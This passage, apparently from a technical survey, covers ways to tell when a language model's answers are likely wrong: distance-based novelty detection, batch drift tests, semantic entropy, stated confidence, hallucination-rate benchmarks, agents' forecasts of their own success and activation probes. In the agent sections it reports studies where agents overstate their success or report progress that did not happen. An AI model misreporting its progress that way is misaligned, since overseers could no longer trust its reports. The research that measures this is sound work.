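P(other | x) / P(reference | x) = [ p(x | other) / p(x | reference) ] × [ P(other) / P(reference) ].

A model of the reference data gives only p(x | reference). In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Reference values follow a bell curve centered on 0, and values from another source follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the reference curve, so a detector based only on the reference data gives them the same score. But 2 is about 7.4 times as probable under the other curve as under the reference curve, while −2 is only about 1/400 as probable.

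How familiar an input seems also depends on the level of detail. Suppose half the pictures in a set show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with every breed of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any dog 100 times less probable than any cat, although dogs and cats are equally familiar in the sense most people would care about.

Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Combining features with confidence helped on some image collections but not consistently. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection of most new kinds of object, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an "other" class worked only for things that resembled the training examples of that class. Methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights became less useful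 for detection with more training data, which shrinks this uncertainty even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest lacked features to separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Part of this critique applies directly to language. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on varied sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs that match questions with Wikipedia sentences. The caption pairs require the judgment BART learned to make, so accepting them may do no harm if it gets them right, but accepting the question pairs is more worrying because they require a different judgment.

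A general-purpose encoder has probably learned far more distinctions than a classifier of three kinds of image, and it is unlikely to confuse dogs with cats. Irrelevant features are still a problem, because an email's embedding reflects its subject, tone and length, while the difficulty for the late-fee model may lie in a few words such as "about two weeks". A user also has a different goal from the one Li and colleagues discuss, since the user wants to know whether the answer will be wrong, wherever the input came from. Li and colleagues point out that a good model should handle many shifts, such as pictures from a different hospital, and flagging those inputs only causes extra work.

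### False alarms and missed errors in the logs

Ievtushenko and colleagues measured how well distance detects both unfamiliar inputs and errors. They gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and asked which functions were vulnerable. The distance measure told unfamiliar code from familiar code with an AUROC of 0.739, but it was much worse at detecting wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.593 for the fine-tuned encoder's own errors and 0.556 for those of a separate language model, Qwen2.5-Coder.

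Distance still carried some information. The encoder was right on 83% of the tenth of functions nearest to its training data and on 48% of the farthest tenth, where guessing would give about 50%. But the kind of unfamiliarity mattered as well:

| Kind of code | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a later year | 0.71 | 57% |
| Projects missing from training | about 0.65 | 52% |
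| Use of memory after its release | 0.57 | 54% |
| Writing outside a block of memory | 0.55 | 72% |

The first two rows group functions by source and the last two by type of flaw, so the same function can appear in both groupings. Code from later years was the most distant, but the encoder did worse on code from new projects. The two types of flaw were almost equally distant, but the encoder's accuracy on them differed by 18 points. The encoder was right on only 61% of all functions, so the pattern might differ for a model that is usually right.

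A detector can therefore flag harmless novelty, and it can pass hard inputs that look familiar. Suppose the late-fee company receives 2,000 emails in a month and the detector flags 120. Staff check the model's answers to all 120 and to a random 300 of the other 1,880. They find that 90 of the flagged emails come from customers whose new accounting software adds a long footer, and the model answered all 90 correctly. Harmless novelty typically appears in a log as a sudden group of flagged inputs that share a visible feature and have an error rate no higher than usual. The company can remove the footer before computing the embedding, or add the checked emails to the reference set. It shouldn't add unchecked emails, because the model may have answered some of them wrongly, and the detector would then pass similar emails.

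In the random sample of passed emails, the model got nine of 300 wrong, which suggests about 56 wrong answers among all 1,880. Eight of the nine emails are from customers who paid an invoice in two installments. The distances of these eight are no larger than those of correctly answered emails, so a stricter threshold would mainly add false alarms. The company should treat emails about installments as a separate kind, which a simple program could recognize by the two payment dates, and test the model on them. The company could not have found this problem in the log of flagged emails, so some of the inputs a detector passes still need to be checked.

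### Comparing batches to find drift

The mix of inputs can also change without any single input looking unusual. If the share of emails about several invoices rises from 10% to 40%, each email still resembles ones the company has tested, but the average error rate may change. To detect the shift, the company must compare a batch of new emails with a batch of old ones.

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, present a test that needs only nearest neighbors. It pools the two batches and counts how many reference inputs have another reference input as their nearest neighbor. With 1,000 old emails and 1,000 new ones from the same mix, about 500 of the old emails should have an old neighbor. Now suppose 900 of the old emails and 600 of the new ones concern one invoice and the rest concern several, and that the nearest neighbor of an email is always a random email of the same kind.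 The expected count is

900 × 899/1,499 + 100 × 99/499 ≈ 560.

The company can check whether 560 could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times and recounting each time. If the shuffled counts almost never reach 560, the mix has probably changed. Counting the kinds of input directly is simpler when a program can recognize them, but the neighbor test can also reveal changes that nobody thought to count.

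The prompts people send to language models change considerably over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared batches of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two sets of texts that ranges from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for very similar ones. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates.

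The researchers also fine-tuned models on one batch's source and compared their answers with those of models whose training data included the source of the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and the remaining comparisons were mostly ties:

| Batches compared | MAUVE | Model trained on other prompts lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all English prompts | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
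| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Perplexity stayed close to its level for random batches, so it would have missed much of this drift. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that this is because the models had been pretrained on so much varied text.

The size of the drift poorly predicted how much it hurt the models' performance. The models lost about twice as often on prompts from different user groups as on prompts from different months, even though the prompts from different groups overlapped more. This may be partly because both models in the comparisons over time had trained on prompts from the early months. Language may also explain part of the gap between regions, since a sample prompt from Paris is in French although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

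A drift alarm should therefore lead to new tests before anyone judges the model. If only the proportions of the tested kinds of email have changed, the company can recalculate the average error rate with the new proportions. If a new kind of email has appeared, the company needs to grade the model on a sample of that kind before relying on it for those emails.

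## Reading uncertainty from the model's answers

In the late-fee company's log, eight of the nine errors that the detector missed were on emails about installments, which look much like the rest of the mail. The model's output may still hold a clue. For example, the model might calculate a different fee each time it reads the same email, or give its own answer a low probability. People commonly use five signals of this kind:

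| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | One answer | The average probability of its tokens | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same input | The share that match | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, sorted by meaning | A number that is 0 if all mean the same | Text only in its simplest form |
| P(true) | The question and the model's answer | The probability that the model gives to "True" | Token probabilities |
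| Stated confidence | A request for a percentage, or the hedges in an answer | A number or a phrase such as "probably" | Text only |

### How each signal works

Token probability takes the least compute because it needs no extra call to the model. Longer answers have a lower total probability simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. However, many providers don't show these probabilities. The measure also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. A model that always gives a fee of $36 may still split its probability between "The fee is $36" and "You owe $36", which lowers the probability of each.

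Measuring agreement between answers avoids the wording problem because it compares only the final answers. The user sends the same input several times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how many answers match. This works only if the model chooses its tokens partly at random, since otherwise every answer will be identical.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text. A program first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Typically, a small language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and the program puts them in one group if both do. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group,

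semantic entropy = −( p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ).

Suppose a customer paid a $2,400 invoice "about two weeks" late, and the company asks the model for the fee ten times. Six answers say $33.60, for 14 days. Three say $36, for 15 days, and one says $24, for ten working days. The entropy is

−( 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30.

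The original version of semantic entropy weights each group of answers by token probability instead of counting the answers in it, but counting may work better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on long research tasks, counting separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the weighted version.

To measure P(true), the user shows the model its own answer, asks something like "Is the proposed answer true?", and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

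Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, because hedges such as "possibly" appear in a model's answers without anyone asking for them. By default, these hedges are almost unrelated to how much the model's answers vary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this to 0.60 at most.

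The team then had each model answer thousands of questions ten times each, added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the other answers to the same question were compatible with it, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. "Likely", for example, stood for 55% to 70%. The scores rose to as much as 0.79, while accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points. One trained model wrote that it was "unlikely" that the person it named had directed a certain film, which is an odd answer but would at least prompt the reader to check another source.

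### Consistent answers can be wrong

Now suppose a customer paid half of a $2,400 invoice on time and the other half 15 days late. The fee should be $18, but the model overlooks the first payment and answers $36 all ten times. Agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, as they would be if all ten answers were right. A model fine-tuned by Eikema and colleagues' method would call the answer "certain".

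Chen, Da and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of clustering. The methods measure how tightly a model's answers group together, without comparing them to anything outside the model. Low entropy therefore shows that the answers agree, whether or not they are correct.

They extend the argument to P(true), which they describe as clustering inside the network. Their evidence is a plot of one model's activations, in which answers with high and low P(true) lie in separate regions. This is less convincing, because a network has to represent its confidence somewhere to output it, and the plot doesn't show whether that confidence is accurate.

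Chen and colleagues also found that the methods differ on which questions are uncertain. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer a set of science questions and listed the tenth that each method rated most uncertain. Based on the overlap they report, the lists for semantic entropy and P(true) shared only about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% expected by chance. This could mean that at least one of the methods is poor, or that they catch different errors and would work better together.

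An obvious reply is that consistency works well enough in practice, and there is good evidence for it. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on math problems and factual questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and question set:

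| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.66 | 20 points |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.62 | 30 points |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 27 points |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 0.84 | 9 points |

Stated confidence did badly even though the researchers had chosen the best of ten prompts for it. The probability of the final answer may be a poor signal because a model that has already reasoned to a conclusion only has to copy it, and it does so with near certainty even when the reasoning was wrong.

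Agreement worked better on some datasets than on others. For the five Qwen models in the study, its AUROC was 0.90 on multilingual math and 0.89 on trivia, but 0.72 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The models answered only 21% to 46% of the WebQuestions set correctly.

Chen and colleagues reply that such averages depend mostly on easy cases, in which the model is wrong and its answers vary. Suppose the late-fee model gets 100 of 1,000 emails wrong. Its answers vary on 70 of these, and on the other 30 it makes the same mistake every time. It also answers unanimously on 700 of the 900 emails it gets right. So 30 of its 730 unanimous answers, or 4.1%, are wrong. That is much lower than its overall error rate of 10%, but still about twice the company's limit of 2%. Asking the model a hundred times instead of ten would not remove the 30 repeated mistakes.

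Both sides can therefore be right, and how much consistency helps depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes. The company can measure this by rerunning the 24 emails with vague dates that the model got wrong in testing, ten times each. If the model gives the same wrong fee every time on 15 of them, checking whether its answers agree can catch at most nine of the 24 errors. To catch the rest, the company needs a signal that someone has checked against correct answers. Chen and colleagues favor methods trained on graded answers, such as probes of a model's activations.

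### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

When answers do vary, the question may leave out information or the model may lack knowledge. A model that can calculate late fees may still give three different amounts for "about two weeks", because the email doesn't state the number of days. If someone asks where an obscure composer was born, the model may name several towns because it never learned the right one. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The entropy can be 0.90 in both cases, but the customer can resolve the first by supplying the date of payment, while the second requires a reliable source.

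One way to separate the causes is to write out the possible readings of the question, ask about each one separately and see how much disagreement remains:

total entropy = entropy due to the choice of reading + average entropy within a reading.

The average weights each reading by how often the model chose it. If the model always answers $33.60 for 14 days, $36 for 15 days and $24 for 10 days, its answers don't vary within any reading, and all 0.90 nats come from the ambiguity. If the answers still vary when the email says "14 days", the model also has trouble with the calculation. Rewording the question about the composer should make little difference, but adding a biography to the prompt should make the answers converge.

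This test requires someone to notice the ambiguity, and low entropy can make it easy to miss. If the model takes "about two weeks" to mean 14 days every time, the entropy is 0 even though the email has no single correct answer. High entropy can be harmless, since ten different suggestions for the name of a bakery may all be good.

### Calibration when the language or subject changes

Generating 100 answers to every question takes too much computation for most uses, so Zollo and colleagues developed a way to predict agreement from one answer. They start with a few hundred ungraded questions, generate two answers to each and record only whether the two match. Among many questions with a similar score, such as a token probability of about 0.8, the share of matching pairs estimates how consistent the model is, although a single pair is weak evidence about its own question. The researchers fit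 a rising step function to these results. For a new question, the model gives one answer, and the function converts that answer's score into a confidence.

The score can be the token probability or the output of a small classifier trained to predict agreement. The classifier normally takes the model's activations as input, but it did about as well with vectors from a separate encoder, so the method also works for models available only through a provider.

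To see how well the confidence holds up, the researchers calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another. These are the calibration errors in percentage points:

| Method | Math, same set | Math, new set | Factual, same set | Factual, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Token probability, corrected | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
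| Trained score, corrected | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

The uncorrected probabilities and the 100-answer method use no calibration questions, so a new set of questions makes little difference to them. The corrected methods lost much of their advantage on the new set. On new math problems, correcting the token probabilities made them worse, presumably because the same probability corresponded to a different level of agreement there.

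Changing the language hurt calibration less than changing the problem set. When the researchers calibrated on some languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested on the rest, the error was 7.6 points for the trained score and 8.1 for the corrected token probabilities. It was 13.5 points for uncorrected probabilities and 17.5 for stated confidence. The problems in every language came from one collection of math problems, so difficulty probably changed less than it did between sets.

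A company that moves a model to a new subject should therefore repeat the calibration. This takes only two answers to each of a few hundred new questions and no grading. But more questions can't remove every error, because

calibration error ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and correctness.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the first gap shrinks toward zero as the number of calibration questions grows, provided the calibration questions come from the same source as the questions in use. The second gap depends on how often the model is consistently wrong, and measuring it requires graded answers.

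### How often models guess

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models fail to do this when they don't know a fact. The test has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health and software engineering. It defines the "hallucination rate" as

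wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

In late October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The rate also depends on the effort setting, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort.

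A model can have a high hallucination rate even when few of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It must therefore have got about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gave, because it knew so many. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, if it often declines when it doesn't know the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

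Developers can change the rate considerably from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models learn to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model scores highest if it always guesses. Developers who tune their models for high scores on such tests reward guessing, even if they would prefer an honest refusal. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if it rewards correct answers and treats errors and refusals alike.

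Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, p must be above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in a test's instructions so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

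### Agents' forecasts before they start

An agent can spend an hour and a lot of money on a task before anyone sees that it has failed, so it would help if the agent could predict whether it will succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their probability of completing various command-line tasks, then had each model try every task 32 times. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

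Experience of failure helps some models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment in which each model received a series of nine contract offers for programming tasks. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the model had an even chance of being able to do each task. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates stayed too high.

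Another approach is to ask the model about the task instead of its chance of success. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' ratings of the effort a task requires predicted success with less calibration error than their stated confidence did. Difficulty ratings were also moderately useful in the work on demand profiles.

### Forecasts during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their chances of success better once the work is done, using 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, first from the task and the existing code, and later with access to the finished change. This copy could read files but not run tests.

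| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models' estimates were slightly worse after they saw the finished change, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A plausible-looking solution may distract from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the task required knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After the work, the estimate rose to 82% because the code looked sound, but the change failed.

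Telling the second copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement came from lowering all the estimates by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction reduced the error to one point, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates are all close to the average success rate of 35%.

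Final estimates were much more useful in the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied. Five open-weight models searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, mostly better than semantic entropy and other measures that need eight complete attempts. The estimates may have been more useful than in the software tasks because an agent can check on a web page whether a person fits every clue in the question, while an agent that can't run the tests can judge code only by reading it.

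Halfway through the research tasks, however, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later drops is a poor guide to the final answer. In BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of attempts changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes. The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it.

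Other studies also found little useful information in models' mid-task estimates. Kaddour and colleagues saw estimates fall during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts, and on average they fell slightly more in successes than in failures. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked, which was no more helpful. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated homes, sometimes making an agent's actions fail or undoing its progress. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks. Their forecasts of the final result improved as the task went on, but they overestimated their current progress more in the later stages.

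Training can make an agent's confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome. The table gives the AUROC on recorded attempts, along with that of a simple formula that uses only the number of steps taken and the length of the output:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Steps and length alone |
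|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventures | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three environments, the simple formula did better than the trained confidence. Training still helped, since the confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 after Hathidara removed the influence of steps and length. In live household tasks, the trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Such a forecast is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than for deciding when to stop it.

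## Reading the model's internal activations

When a model gives the same wrong fee ten times in a row, its answers show no uncertainty. Its activations may still differ from those that lead to a correct fee, and a probe can learn the difference from graded answers. Building a probe requires access to the activations, which usually means having the model's weights. Providers of closed models return text and at most some token probabilities. The late-fee company uses a provider's model, so it would have to rely on the provider or switch to a model whose weights it can download.

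### How to build a probe

Suppose the company switches. It runs the new model on emails with known fees and marks each answer right or wrong. For each email, it records the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the first point at which the network has processed the whole email. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's activations for a token are 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier assigns a weight to each number:

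estimated chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Once the weights are known, the calculation takes almost no time, and the company can do it before the model writes anything.

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is almost no evidence that it works. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can nearly always split 1,120 emails perfectly into two groups, even groups chosen at random. The company should therefore limit the size of the probe's weights as it trains and judge the probe only on emails not used in training, including some on new subjects.

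### Predicting failure before the reasoning starts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, built such probes for four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 80% of about 120 math competition problems and tested them on the rest, with equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy whether it would solve the problem. Solved problems that a probe had placed close to the dividing line took the model 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those farther from it.

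The researchers caution that the probes may partly be detecting how difficult a question is, rather than what the particular model can do. A probe that detects only difficulty would miss questions that look easy but that this model gets wrong, such as an altered riddle. To check this, they trained classifiers on simpler information. Classifiers given only the competition a problem came from were 63% to 67% accurate, and those given surface features such as length and notation were 56% to 72% accurate. The activations clearly contain more information than that, but much of a problem's difficulty lies in its mathematics, which these controls don't measure.

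The probes were less accurate on other material:

| Questions | Accuracy of linear probes |
|---|---|
| Competition math | 97–99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions for experts) | 89–96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 81–94% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77–94% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 70–89% |

The GPQA-Diamond figures are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test set of 16 questions, so they are very rough. On GSM8K the models fail so rarely that a probe has few failures to learn from. For programming, the first 2% of the written reasoning was a better guide than the activations. Comparing the number of uncertain phrases, such as "I might be wrong", with the number of confident ones gave an accuracy of 97% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a programming task's difficulty is less apparent from the question, so the signal appears only after the model starts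 working on it.

### How wording affects what a probe can read

Haller and colleagues, whose altered statements came up in the discussion of perplexity, tested whether a model's activations still distinguish true from false when a statement looks less like the training data. They studied ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took some statements from a collection of simple facts and made others by combining questions from three benchmarks with right and wrong answers. They trained two kinds of probe, a linear one and a small neural network, on the activations at each statement's last token, and compared them with P(true).

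The team trained new probes for each alteration, using statements altered in the same way. The results therefore show how well a probe can do when it is trained on the altered text, and a probe trained only on clean text might well do worse.

On simple facts, the alterations had different effects on the neural-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Alteration | Perplexity | Separation of true from false |
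|---|---|---|
| Typos or stray punctuation | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Unusual word order | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Negation | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Translation into French or Spanish | Hardly changes | Falls more sharply |

Translation is the most worrying case, because someone who used perplexity to decide when to trust the probe would get no warning. Negation did not affect the probes but made P(true) noticeably worse. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. The new probes handled negated statements, so the activations do contain the information, but the earlier probes had learned a rule that worked only without negation.

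The separation fell about four times as steeply on MMLU questions as on simple facts. It fell just as steeply on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in a normal test, so a correct answer to the original wording did not indicate a more robust internal representation.

Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model. Its decline on simple facts was more than three times as steep as the 8B model's, though its P(true) was slightly more robust than the smaller model's. A larger model has more activations per token, so its probes may simply need more training examples. Gemma 3 4B's decline was close to zero on all four sets of statements, so the paper's conclusion that the separation degrades in every model is too strong.

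The team also compared subjects within MMLU. True and false statements about sociology and marketing stayed fairly easy to separate, while those about world history were easy to separate at first but became much harder. The amount of training data on a subject, as judged by perplexity, did not explain the difference. Electrical engineering was robust even though it was less familiar to the model than US history, which was fragile. The team concludes that adding more text on a subject may do little to make a model's knowledge of it robust. However, perplexity is an imperfect measure of coverage. History questions tend to be long, and long texts often have lower perplexity because each word has more context.

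### Counting internal features

*At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) relies on sparse autoencoders, the tools Bohacek and colleagues used to find gaps in benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time, and unfamiliar text activated more features. In a small model trained on stories without typos, a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of MMLU questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active features. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of words, and to 68.8% with typos in 75%. More than half of that drop occurred with typos in only 5% of words, so a slight increase in unfamiliarity can come with a large loss of accuracy.

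The researchers combine two signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score":

energy = reconstruction error / s + sum over features of zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The reconstruction error measures how badly the features reproduce the activations, and s is its median on the autoencoder's training data. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. Rare features count for more, so a feature active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength, and one active in 10% adds 2.2 times. In the small model, clean stories had an average score of 527.9, and the same stories with typos in half the words averaged 568.7. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean stories, so judging a single story by its score would often give the wrong answer. As with perplexity, results for groups of texts don't show which individual questions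 a model will get wrong.

To correct for unfamiliarity, the team also fine-tuned Llama to make its features for error-filled speech transcripts more like its features for the original text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but accuracy on the original text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement seems to have had little to do with transcription errors.

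*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses features to detect requests outside an assistant's intended subject. The method records which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next in texts on that subject, then flags texts with unusual sequences. In a simple version, using pairs of features in successive layers gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for using each layer separately. The full method did much worse with the smaller of two models on a collection of 150 narrow kinds of request, because many of those requests activate the same features. The late-fee company would probably have the same problem, since an email about installments and one about a single late payment share most of their concepts.

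### How close the model came to a different token

A probe needs graded answers, but some detectors based on activations do not. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2026) adapts two detectors designed for classifiers. A language model's last step resembles classification, because the model scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. Each token's score depends on how well its own weight vector matches the current activations.

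One detector measures how closely the activations line up with the top-scoring token's vector. The other measures how far the activations would have to move for a different token to score as high:

distance = |(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂)| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

Here z is the vector of activations, w₁ and b₁ are the weights and constant for the top-scoring token, and w₂ and b₂ are those for the alternative. Suppose z is (3, 1), w₁ is (1, 0), w₂ is (0, 1), and the constants are zero. The tokens score 3 and 1, so the distance is (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.4. The detector adjusts this distance for the size of the activations and averages the result over the most likely alternatives, then over all tokens in the answer. A low average suggests that the answer is wrong.

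This distance separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 in tests of two small models on two sets of math problems and one set of commonsense questions. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity and 0.59 to 0.70 for semantic entropy, though the researchers calculated semantic entropy from only three answers per question. Measuring the distance added about 2% to the time per token. Liu and colleagues note that its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in TriviaQA.

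This detector has no weights fitted to one subject, so it avoids one way probes fail. But it measures how firmly the model chose its tokens, and a model may firmly choose the tokens of a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two detectors scored about 0.68 and perplexity scored 0.64.

### Where in the network to look

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four points where uncertainty can be measured. In order, they are: what each component of the network adds to the activations, the activations themselves, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each can be computed from the one before, so information can be lost from one point to the next but not gained. For example, different activations can produce identical token probabilities.

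To see how much of the lost information matters, the researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They started with information from 20 sampled answers and added the earlier points one by one. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where PopQA is another set of factual questions:

| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
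| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also activations | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also each component's contribution | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The total gain for the other two models was 0.02 or less. Someone who already samples 20 answers therefore gains only a little on average from reading the activations. Every row includes the sampled answers, so the table doesn't show how well the activations would do alone, which someone who wants to avoid sampling would need to know.

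All the probes got worse at finding errors as the models became more confident. On the open-ended questions, however, the activations added the most for errors made with high confidence, a pattern the average does not show. Liang and colleagues' results thus give some support to using probes for mistakes that a model repeats every time.

### A probe has its own training distribution

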